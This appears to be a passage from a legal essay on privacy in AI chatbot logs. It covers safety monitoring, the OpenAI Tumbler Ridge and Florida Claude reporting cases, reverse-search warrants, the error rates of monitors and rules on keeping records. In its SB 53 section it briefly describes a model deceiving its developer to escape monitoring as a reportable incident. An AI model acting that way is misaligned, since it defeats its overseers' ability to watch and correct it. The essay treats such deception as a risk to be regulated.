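The Stored Communications Act limits both what the government can demand from a provider and what a provider can disclose voluntarily. If it covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues, Section 2702 forbids companies that serve the public to disclose the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. It does not stop them from reading the contents themselves. The main exceptions would apply to a threat in a safety log as follows.

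| Exception | What it permits | Would it cover the husband's threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Giving a government body contents that relate to an emergency, if the provider believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Yes, if staff honestly think the danger is that pressing |
| Consent | Disclosure that the user, or another qualifying party to the communication, has agreed to | Perhaps. The company would point to its terms, and the user could reply that nobody reads them |
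| Protecting the provider | Disclosure needed to protect the provider's own rights or property | No, though it could cover an attack on the company's systems |
| Accidental discovery | Giving police contents that the provider obtained inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime | Probably not, because the monitor was looking for threats |

In 2002, Congress loosened the emergency exception by requiring only a good-faith belief in the danger instead of a reasonable one, and by removing the word "immediate" from the description of the danger. The danger must still call for disclosure without delay. The exception permits a company to report but does not require it to.

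A company's privacy policy can allow more disclosure than the emergency exception does. Anthropic's policy, quoted in Constantin (2026), *'You are never truly anonymous'*, allows the company to share data with police when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". A threat to burn down an empty warehouse would satisfy the policy but not the exception, so Anthropic would need another basis for sharing the data, most likely the user's consent to the policy.

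The wording of the Act's emergency exception does not cover reports to foreign police, such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States. An American company could still give the RCMP a user's name, because the Act's limits on sharing such records apply only when the recipient is an American government body. To pass on what the user had written, the company would need the user's consent or another route, such as a report to the FBI.

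### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about two dozen others. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI confirmed the outline in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that people then reviewed it for breaches of the rules and for a possible report to police. The company closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a report. OpenAI discovered a second account used by the shooter only after the authorities published the shooter's name, and then gave that account to the police. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm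 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

Victims' families dispute how OpenAI reached its decision. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the April lawsuits claim that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management chose to deactivate the account instead. Later complaints, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. What reform should look like depends partly on whether these allegations are true. If they are, the monitoring worked and executives ignored it, but if OpenAI's account is complete, its reviewers applied a threshold that was too high.

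OpenAI first defended the decision by arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). After ministers summoned its executives and threatened regulation, O'Leary wrote in her letter that reviewers could now report a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would have reported the June account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

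By her account, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter. The company could therefore have had better rules before the attack but not applied them to an account it had already closed. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said OpenAI would now review old flagged cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI can do such a review only if it has kept the flagged conversations.

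British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This claim is hard to prove because it depends on what the police would have done with the information over eight months. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The Stored Communications Act may be part of the reason, because it has no exception for a foreign government preparing a lawsuit.

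In October, OpenAI went to court in British Columbia to challenge a demand for documents from the province's privacy commissioner, who is investigating the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). By then, the provincial government thought OpenAI had told the police too little.

### The arrest in Lee County, Florida

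The autumn arrest followed the opposite decision. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. In a message early the next morning she mentioned a new gun and, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026), a "last chance". Investigators wrote that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and that a human review team assessed them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at her home without incident. The sheriff says she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

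Court records confirm a felony charge, filed on 30 September, for making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. They don't establish that she meant the threat or that she committed a crime. The account of Anthropic's role comes from investigators. As of early October the company had not commented on the case, though its public documents describe a similar combination of automated classifiers and human review.

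If the investigators' account is right, this is a simple case under *Jacobsen*. A company monitored its service for its own reasons, its employees read the messages, and deputies then read the same messages. A defence lawyer would want to know how much of the conversation Anthropic sent, how much of it the employees had opened, and whether any agency had asked the company to look for such threats.

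The criminal charge also raises the question of whether typing a threat to Claude counts as sending it. Florida's statute covers threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Someone who writes a threat in a diary and keeps it in a drawer has not sent it to anyone, but a prosecutor could argue that a message to Claude is different because Anthropic's staff may read it. The company's safety monitoring would then supply one element of the offence as well as the evidence for it. The defence could answer that she was talking to a program and never expected a person to see the messages. If the prosecutor's argument succeeds, companies will find it harder to encourage people to discuss violent thoughts with a chatbot instead of acting on them.

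Outsiders can't tell how often such reports happen. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures exclude reports the company makes on its own initiative.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

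Supporters of a legal duty can point out that companies now make these decisions alone and have a commercial interest in the result. A report may frighten customers, and a decision not to report rarely becomes public unless someone dies. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, use Tumbler Ridge to argue for bringing chatbots under Canada's planned online-safety law. A legal duty also has precedents. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

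But a reviewer knows much less than a therapist does, having seen only a few messages from a stranger who may be writing fiction. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". If companies were penalised for failing to report but not for reporting too much, they would tend to report doubtful cases. False alarms, each of which could bring armed officers to someone's home, would greatly outnumber real attackers unless the threshold for reporting were high.

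Geist (2026), another Canadian law professor, prefers to make companies publish their reporting policies, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. Bill C-34, the online-safety bill that followed, largely takes this approach. Geist (2026) explains that it would make companies disclose "the criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide to notify police, and how many notifications they make. A review after five years would consider whether to impose a duty. A new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

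An Epoch Times opinion piece on the bill's AI provisions argues that even this would push companies to monitor and report more, because their obligations are unclear and penalties can reach 3% of global revenue. The concern is reasonable, though publishing the number of reports would at least show whether this was happening.

In the United States, the wording of a legal duty would also affect whether prosecutors could use the evidence. A law that required companies to report credible threats their staff had already found would resemble the child-abuse statute, and courts would probably continue to treat the monitoring as private. A law that required them to scan every conversation for threats would make the scanning a government search. The government would then have to justify searching everyone without a warrant, for a purpose much closer to ordinary policing than that of the railway tests.

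A law that punishes companies for missing threats they should have found falls between these. It would not order companies to scan, but no sensible company would risk stopping. *Skinner* suggests that courts should consider that pressure, not just whether there was an order. Official guidelines on what to report would strengthen the argument that the scanning counts as the government's, especially if an agency expected to receive the results. A state would also face the obstacle that Section 2702 has no general exception for disclosures required by state law. Congress wrote a specific exception for child-abuse reports and would probably need to write another for threats.

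A narrow duty based on what reviewers actually conclude seems the most defensible version. It would have applied to Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI's reviewers found a credible threat, which the families say they did and OpenAI denies. But a company could escape the duty by reviewing less.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act reach

Two American state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents, but these mostly don't include dangerous users. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach closely but sets a 72-hour deadline.

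California's definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make it work), if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to build. The definition doesn't cover a user who describes plans for a shooting. It also wouldn't cover the Tumbler Ridge attack, even if a court found that ChatGPT had contributed to it.

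User records could still matter when a qualifying incident occurs. If someone used a model to make a weapon, the developer would have to search its logs to understand what had happened. But the developer doesn't have to include a name or a transcript in its report to California, which requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the facts, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours and would be more likely to identify a user. The federal emergency exception would usually allow this.

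SB 53's other main requirement, that large developers publish a safety framework, may affect monitoring more. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the state can fine developers that do not follow theirs. A developer that promises in its framework to monitor conversations for weapons misuse therefore makes a voluntary practice enforceable. A defendant could cite this as the kind of encouragement that mattered in *Skinner*. The comparison is weak, because California does not specify which conversations to monitor, override users' contracts or receive the logs. It would be stronger if regulators began telling developers what to monitor for.

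### Government evaluators with live data

When a government evaluator reads real users' conversations, for example to test whether a company's monitor misses anything, there is no private search to rely on because an official is reading the records. If chat logs have Fourth Amendment protection, this reading is a search even if the official cares only about the model. The same should be true if a contractor reads the logs for the agency, or if company employees run a query at the evaluator's request.

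The government could still defend the search as reasonable by pointing to *Skinner*, since testing a safety system is not ordinary policing. That defence would depend on what happened to the results. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment, but the Supreme Court found that the immediate purpose was to gather evidence, and held that the tests required a warrant or the patients' consent. An evaluator who routinely reported suspicious users to the police would have much the same problem. The defence would be stronger if the evaluator recorded only the monitor's errors.

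The Stored Communications Act is probably the more immediate obstacle. It has no exception for research or model evaluation, so a company would generally need its customers' consent before letting an American agency read their conversations, even if the agency has the power to inspect the company itself. Foreign evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute are not bound by the Fourth Amendment when they act alone, but Section 2702 of the Act still restricts what an American company may show them, because its ban on disclosing contents applies to any recipient. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by using invented conversations or volunteers, although a monitor that works on invented attacks may miss real ones.

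## Screening everyone to find a few

A safety monitor reads everyone's conversations to find reasons for suspicion. Police normally need *suspicion*, meaning a factual reason to connect a particular person or place with a crime, before they search.

### General warrants

The Fourth Amendment forbids *general warrants*, which let officers search or arrest people without naming them. The rule comes partly from a case in 1763, when *The North Briton*, a London newspaper, attacked a speech by King George III. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered his messengers to arrest its authors, printers and publishers and seize their papers, without naming any of them. They arrested 49 people. English judges later ruled such orders unlawful, and American colonists had a similar grievance against the writs that let customs officers search any house for smuggled goods. The amendment requires both probable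 cause and particularity, so officers need a reason to search someone and can't choose for themselves whom to search.

Suspecting a group is usually not enough to justify searching every member's records. The Colorado Supreme Court's *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023) describes *People v. Gutierrez* (2009), in which officers searched nearly 5,000 clients' files at a tax preparer's office for signs of identity theft. About 1,300 files, more than a quarter, contained mismatched identity numbers, including Gutierrez's. The court still ruled the search unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect him in particular before they opened his file. Monitoring ordinary conversations is likely to turn up evidence of wrongdoing in a far smaller share of them.

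In a *reverse search*, investigators start with a description and go through everyone's records to find whoever matches it. The argument that this amounts to a general warrant goes as follows:

1. The government needs a reason to suspect someone before it searches that person's records.
2. A reverse search goes through the records of everyone in a database.
3. For nearly all of these people, the government has no such reason.
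4. So a reverse search is unlawful, even if it finds the culprit.

Prosecutors mostly dispute the second premise. They argue that a computer has not searched a record if it passes over the record without showing it to anyone.

### Searching by place and by keyword

Reverse searches quickly became routine. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*. Pfefferkorn writes that they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States.

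Okello Chatrie's lawyers argued that the warrant in his case was a general warrant because its first step covered every phone near the credit union. The government replied that it had asked for specific information and had good reason to think Google held it. Justice Kagan left the argument to the appeals court, but said that judges must consider the technology when they decide whether a warrant is particular enough, so some warrants of this kind could still be valid.

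Justice Jackson objected to the later steps, and her objection holds even if the first step was lawful. The warrant gave officers no criteria for narrowing the list, so they could choose people and obtain more sensitive data about them without persuading a magistrate that the data would help. A judge can fix this by writing the criteria into the warrant or by making officers return for approval before each step, though neither change would satisfy someone who objects to the first step.

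The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, does object to the first step. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), which concerned the robbery of a mail carrier, it held that geofence warrants are general warrants and always unlawful. The area on the map was small, but Google had to look through 592 million accounts to find out who had been inside it. The court admitted the evidence anyway because the officers had acted in good faith. Venable's *Figuring Out the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court took *Chatrie* partly to resolve the resulting disagreement between appeals courts. However, the Court settled only whether there had been a search.

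The reasoning in *Smith* could turn even a request for one named customer's records into a search of every customer, because the company's software may run through the whole customer list to find the right one. Nobody calls that a search of them all. The best reply is that looking up a name does not examine what is in anyone else's account, whereas Google had to compare each user's recorded positions with the circle on the map. The same distinction applies to AI logs. A company can find an account by its email address without reading any prompts, but it must check what people typed to find out who wrote a certain sentence.

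Two state supreme courts have considered reverse searches for words, and they disagree. In the Colorado case, someone set fire to a Denver house in August 2020, killing five people. Police obtained at least 23 warrants without finding a suspect. They then asked Google who had searched for the address in the fifteen days before the fire. Google refused two versions of the warrant on privacy grounds. In response to a third, which asked for no names, it produced 61 searches by eight accounts. Police then obtained another warrant to identify the five accounts in Colorado. They ruled out a relative of the victims and one other person, leaving three people, including Gavin Seymour.

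Four of the seven justices found this warrant particular enough. Google's computer had looked for nine versions of one address over a short period, and "no human" had seen anything that didn't match. The majority assumed, without deciding, that police needed a reason to suspect each user, and admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds. The other three justices thought the search unconstitutional, though one agreed that the evidence could be admitted. Justice Monica Márquez wrote in dissent that the majority had confused the place searched, which was a billion people's search histories, with the few records police took. She argued that, by the majority's logic, the search in *Gutierrez* would have been lawful if the tax files had been electronic.

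I find her criticism of the majority's legal reasoning persuasive, because a warrant that describes a stolen ring but lets police search every house is still not particular. But the majority was right that the search was much less intrusive than opening 5,000 files by hand. The majority also warned that broader search terms would need a new analysis, and that police could not use such a warrant to find out who had looked up a church or a doctor's office unconnected with a crime.

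In Pennsylvania, police investigating a rape obtained a similar warrant for records of Google searches for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. Google found two searches for her address a few hours before it, which led police to John Kurtz, who was later convicted of that assault and others. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) reports that the state's supreme court found that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records of ordinary, "unprotected" searches. According to TechSpot, Justice David Wecht's opinion compared Google to banks and phone companies, and left open how the law treats people who hide their traffic with a virtual private network. Criminal Legal News calls it an opinion "announcing the judgment of the court", which usually means that no majority joined all its reasoning.

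Both men lost, but the courts gave the police different rules. In Colorado, officers need a valid warrant to learn who searched for an address, while under the reasoning in *Kurtz* they might not need one. That reasoning looks weaker after *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a phone user's records at Google like a customer's records at a bank. But the Court did not decide whether search terms are protected, so the conflict remains.

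### The warrant for a ChatGPT user

The 2025 Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI started from ChatGPT prompts that investigators already had. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how an undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its answers. The prompts were harmless, and one asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Their only use to investigators was to identify his account.

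The government sought the account used for these exchanges, along with its owner's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. Police have since arrested a suspect.

This was a reverse search in form, because investigators had the text of prompts and wanted to identify who wrote them, but it had little in common with a general warrant. The investigating agent had good reason to suspect whoever wrote the prompts, and the answers were long and unusual enough that another account was very unlikely to match. Pfefferkorn contrasts this with a search for everyone who looked up a street address, which might find an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza courier.

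A broader warrant could easily be written to cover every user who asked how long to fast before a blood test, or how to get a passport quickly. Pfefferkorn calls this a "reverse prompt warrant", and points out that if OpenAI could find one account from its prompts, it can probably find many. Such a warrant would conflict with OpenAI's policy, which requires requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned. But OpenAI could change its policy, or a judge could order it to comply with the warrant.

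There appears to be no public warrant requiring an AI company to identify every user who typed certain words, but courts often seal warrants, so one may already exist. An article by Best Lawyers, a legal directory, describes the known demands as targeted and argues that a demand for everyone who asked about a subject would face the same objection as the geofence warrant in *Smith*.

With AI, investigators could also ask for a search by meaning rather than by exact words. The Denver police had to guess the words the arsonists might have typed, and a judge could check that the search was narrow by reading the nine versions of an address. A language model can search for anyone who seems to be planning to leave the country, however they phrase it. The warrant would then cover whoever the model classified as fitting that description, so neither the judge nor the police could say in advance which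 people it covered.

### Reading by machine

The rule against general warrants does not stop a company from having a model read every conversation on its own service. Whether this wrongs the users depends largely on whether a machine intrudes on someone by examining their words and moving on, the question that divided the Colorado justices.

Supporters of machine screening can cite the law on sniffer dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a dog's sniff of an air traveller's luggage was not a search. The bag stayed closed, and the sniff revealed only whether it contained drugs. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a car that police had stopped for speeding. As with the powder test in *Jacobsen*, a sniff that reveals only illegal drugs takes away no privacy the law protects. Applied to a monitor, the argument is:

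1. An inspection invades privacy only if it reveals something a person may legitimately keep private.
2. A monitor that flags only harmful conversations reveals nothing about the rest.
3. Nobody may legitimately keep a harmful conversation private.
4. So the monitor invades nobody's privacy.

The second premise requires a monitor that hardly ever makes mistakes. Justice David Souter objected in his *Caballes* dissent that drug-sniffing dogs are fallible, citing a study in which they gave false alerts in 12.5% to 60% of tests. A monitor's false alert can be more intrusive than a dog's, because a reviewer may read about someone's marriage, while an officer opens a suitcase full of clothes.

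The third premise is weaker still. Possessing cocaine is a crime whatever the owner intends, but very little text is illegal in itself. A description of a poisoning might come from a murderer, a novelist or a frightened parent whose child has swallowed something. The monitor can tell them apart only by interpreting the conversation, including its lawful parts. The dog-sniff argument therefore fits software that recognises known abuse images much better than a language model.

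A different defence is that privacy is lost only when a person sees something. Kerr made a legal version of this argument in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005), where he argued that a search of computer data happens when information is exposed to human observation, for instance on a screen. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued the same year that sifting by computer protects privacy because it keeps intelligence officers from seeing most private data. The Colorado majority made a similar point when it remarked that no human had seen the other records.

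This view explains why few people object to spam filters, which examine every email. It also allows a company to monitor its service without employing thousands of people to read conversations. Seymour's lawyers took the opposite position in a brief published by NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association. They argued that any intrusion into a user's data, however small, is a trespass, and that automation makes it worse. They have a point about scale, because Lord Halifax's messengers could visit only a limited number of houses, while a computer can check a billion search histories. The labour required no longer limits how many people the government can examine.

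The comparison with spam filters is also weak because a safety monitor's mistakes can do more harm. A spam filter may wrongly send a message to the junk folder, but a safety monitor can block an answer, suspend an account or attach a label such as "possible self-harm" to a user before any person has looked. If the company then acts on the label, the lack of human review leaves the user worse off, since a person might have seen that the conversation was a draft of a novel.

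The argument about human exposure therefore shows at most that machine reading is a small intrusion when it leaves no flag, score or lasting record. Even then, users have to trust the company not to change what the monitor looks for. Someone could edit a paragraph of instructions so that a system built to find people planning attacks looks for people planning labour strikes, and users would have no way of noticing.

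### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if harmful conversations are rare enough. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second monitor then checks the flagged conversations, again catching 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

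| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by the second | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

After the first stage, more than 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. Before any monitoring, the odds that a given conversation is harmful are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the rate at which the monitor flags harmful conversations divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. For the first monitor, this ratio is 95% divided by 0.1%, or 950, which raises the odds to about 1 to 105. The second monitor's ratio is 95, which makes the odds nearly even. For half its flags to be right, a single monitor could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

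A monitor's flags are more reliable when the company already has reason to suspect the people it checks. Suppose the company first narrows its search to 1,000 conversations linked to a known attack, and 100 of these are harmful. The first monitor would again catch 95 but would wrongly flag only about one, so 99% of its flags would be right. The improvement comes entirely from checking people who are much more likely to have done something wrong. Without a prior reason to suspect someone, a company should treat a flag as a reason to check further, not as a finding.

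If each conversation takes ten minutes to read, one person would need about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to review the first monitor's flags, but only 32 hours to review those left after the second stage. More importantly for privacy, strangers would read about 100 harmless conversations instead of 10,000. The second stage would also miss five harmful conversations, in addition to the five the first monitor missed. That may be too many if the harm is a shooting, so a company might reasonably send apparent threats to life straight to a person and require two flags for everything else.

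These benefits depend on the two monitors making independent mistakes. Two language models trained in similar ways may both mistake a realistic thriller for a real plan. If the second monitor always flags a tenth of the harmless conversations that the first one flags, nearly 1,100 harmless conversations will reach a reviewer instead of 100, and only about one in 13 of the conversations reviewed will be harmful. A company therefore needs to measure the error rate of the two monitors working in sequence, because multiplying their separate error rates can make the system look far more accurate than it is.

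Measuring what the system misses is harder. In the example, five harmful conversations remain among the nearly 10 million that the first monitor did not flag. A reviewer reading at random would have to read about 2 million to find one. Spot-checking a few thousand users' conversations would therefore invade their privacy and almost certainly reveal nothing about missed attacks. Testing the system with invented attacks is better, despite their limits.

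Real error rates could be much lower or higher than those in the example. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised moderate alerts on fewer than 1 in 10,000 records, while the system that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the 1.47% rate, 10 million conversations would produce about 147,000 mistakes. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that the criteria, volumes and error rates for consumer chatbots are almost entirely hidden from the public. A company could publish how many conversations its reviewers open and what share prove harmful without revealing anything about a particular user.

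The odds also help to decide which records to collect, since a layer of the log is worth collecting only if it helps to separate harmful activity from harmless. As models' visible reasoning becomes a less reliable signal of what they are doing, the case for collecting all of it weakens.

### Whether monitoring deters lawful use

Screening can also lead people it never flags to avoid lawful subjects because their activity might be read, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. American courts take this risk seriously when the government seeks records of what people read. In *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a bookshop must have the chance of a court hearing before police search its customers' purchase records. In *Seymour*, the court decided that using a search engine to find information is also a form of expression, so judges must apply the warrant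 rules with "scrupulous exactitude". A prompt seems to deserve at least as much care, because it often contains the user's own half-formed thoughts as well as the subject they want to read about.

The best-known evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data. Seymour's lawyers cited two studies of the aftermath in another brief published by NACDL. For *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, chosen using a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. Visits had been rising before the revelations, then dropped suddenly and kept declining. Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

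In a 2015 working paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 Google search terms for sensitivity, including whether using one might get someone into trouble with the US government. They then compared how often people in eleven countries searched for each term before and after the revelations. Searches for the terms that raters thought might cause trouble fell. Outside the United States, searches for some merely embarrassing or personal terms also fell.

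Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is lawful, so these results suggest that surveillance deterred some people who had done nothing wrong. But neither study had data on people's motives. Some may have lost interest for other reasons, and others may have kept reading through a more private browser or search engine. The comparison articles in Penney's study make a general loss of interest less likely, but they can't rule out a loss of interest in terrorism alone.

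It is also unclear how far the findings apply to AI companies. The Snowden revelations suddenly exposed secret government monitoring to the world, while AI companies disclose at least some monitoring in their policies, though few people read them. On the other hand, chatbot users disclose more than Wikipedia readers do, and reports of companies passing conversations to the police have made the possible consequences easier to imagine. Growth in chatbot use doesn't show that monitoring deters no one, because people who use a chatbot every day may still never ask it the question that worries them most.

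An AI company could run a better test than either study by counting prompts about sensitive but lawful subjects before and after news of a police report, and comparing those counts with counts of prompts about cooking or spreadsheets. The company would need only totals, but to produce them it would have to search everyone's conversations for the subjects people might be afraid to mention.

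## How long records may be kept

A company can count last month's prompts, or test a new monitor on them, only if it still has them. Storing a record is separate from collecting or reading it. In the clinic errand, the agent collects the sister's email and perhaps no employee ever reads it, but a copy may stay on a server for a month or for years. European courts treat storage itself as an interference with privacy, while American courts have mostly not decided whether it is.

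### Whether an unopened log does harm

The argument for regulating who looks at data, and not whether it is stored, is that a copy of the sister's email doesn't affect her life as long as nobody looks at it. Kerr's view that a search of data happens when a person sees it supports the same conclusion.

Any record a company stores could later be opened by a hacker, an opponent in a lawsuit, the police or a future manager with a different policy, and the company can't know in advance which records those will be. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a breach or a court order exposes everything a company holds. A record deleted after 30 days then has about a 0.16% chance of exposure, compared with about 4% for a record kept for two years and about 13% for one kept for seven.

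In 2018 Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customers' details into a test database while dealing with a server fault, and didn't delete the database afterwards. Digi no longer needed the data by the next year, when an ethical hacker got into the database and told the company.

Storing records can also affect people even if nobody reads them, because users who know about the storage may avoid lawful subjects. This harm depends on what users believe, so deleting logs quickly does little to reduce it unless the company tells them.

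### Ganias and the copied hard drives

The closest American case began in November 2003, when Army investigators searched the office of Stavros Ganias, an accountant in Connecticut. They suspected two of his clients of defrauding the Army, and their warrant covered only those clients' records. Sorting the files on the spot would have taken months, so they copied everything on his three computers, including his own accounts and those of many other clients. Ganias said an agent promised to purge any irrelevant files.

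By December 2004 the investigators had extracted the relevant files, but they kept the rest. One agent later testified that "you never know what data you may need in the future". In 2005 they began to suspect Ganias himself, and in April 2006 they got a second warrant and searched his personal accounts in the 2003 copies. Those copies were the only surviving evidence, because he had changed more than 90 entries in his own files two days after the investigators copied them. A jury convicted him of tax evasion.

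In *United States v. Ganias*, Chin (2014) wrote for three appeals judges who all found that keeping the files had violated the Fourth Amendment. A *seizure* occurs when the government meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of property. Ganias still had his originals, but he had lost exclusive control of their contents for two and a half years. The second warrant did not cure the violation. Chin reasoned that if officers could keep everything until they found a reason to look, every warrant for particular computer files would become a general warrant.

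The full appeals court set that decision aside. In *United States v. Ganias*, Livingston and Lynch (2016) upheld the conviction because the investigators had relied on the second warrant in good faith. They declined to decide whether keeping the copies was lawful, but listed reasons for keeping a complete copy: extracting files can alter them, prosecutors may have to prove that nobody tampered with the evidence, and defendants may want their own experts to search the whole drive. They also accepted that storing irrelevant personal data raises privacy concerns "even if such information is never viewed". Chin dissented and would still have found a violation (Second Circuit, 2016).

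Chin's argument is stronger against reusing the files than against storing them. If the investigators had stored the copies and used them only to authenticate evidence against the two clients, Ganias would have had much less to complain about. Chin came close to saying so in 2014, when he wrote that even a real need to authenticate evidence would not justify using the copy for anything else. But unlike deletion, a ban on reuse is hard to enforce, because officers still have the files and can ask a judge for a second warrant.

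The same problem arises when police get a warrant for a user's chats. Providers often hand over the whole account, and officers then search it for the part the warrant covers. An investigation into one threat could leave police with ninety days of prompts about blood tests, debts and arguments at home. Federal law has no settled rule on when they must delete the material the warrant doesn't cover. *Chatrie* gives Chin's side some support, since Justice Kagan objected to letting the government choose from a comprehensive record after the fact.

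### What American law asks of companies

The Fourth Amendment doesn't limit how long an AI company keeps its own logs, and Congress has never passed a general limit. California's privacy law bars larger businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, applied a similar standard in 2024 against Blackbaud, a software supplier to charities. A hacker had stolen data about former customers that Blackbaud no longer needed, and the Commission treated keeping it so long as an unfair practice in itself. Neither the California law nor the Commission's standard sets a specific number of days.

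Federal law can also make a company keep records for longer. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government can require a provider to preserve a user's existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, without a judge's approval. The request has no effect if the company stores no records. If the Act covers chatbots and a company deletes chats after 30 days, the government has 30 days to send a request before a chat is deleted.

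Courts disagree about whether copying a user's records to preserve them is a seizure. In *Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that preservation requests were not a seizure, because the user could still use his account and the police needed further legal process to see its contents. In *Seymour*, the Colorado Supreme Court reasoned that copying a search history interferes with its owner's possession of it, which supports the opposite conclusion.

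### The European test

In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that storing data about someone's private life interferes with their right to privacy, whether or not anyone later uses it. British police had kept fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles from a boy acquitted of attempted robbery and from Michael Marper, whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped. The Court found this interference disproportionate because the "blanket and indiscriminate" policy ignored the suspect's age and the seriousness of the offence and set no time limit.

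A state may lawfully interfere with privacy if it can justify doing so. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the mass interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights said that the interference grows at each stage, from initial storage through computer filtering to an analyst's reading. This approach suits safety logs better than asking, as American law does, whether storage is a seizure. It treats keeping an unopened log as a small intrusion that needs less justification than human review.

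The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law, has applied stricter limits to laws that make phone and internet companies keep records for the police. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down an EU directive that required them to keep *traffic data* (who contacted whom, when and how) and location data for six months to two years. The Court treated storage by the company and access by the police as separate interferences with privacy. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and set the retention period without regard to how long each kind of data would be useful.

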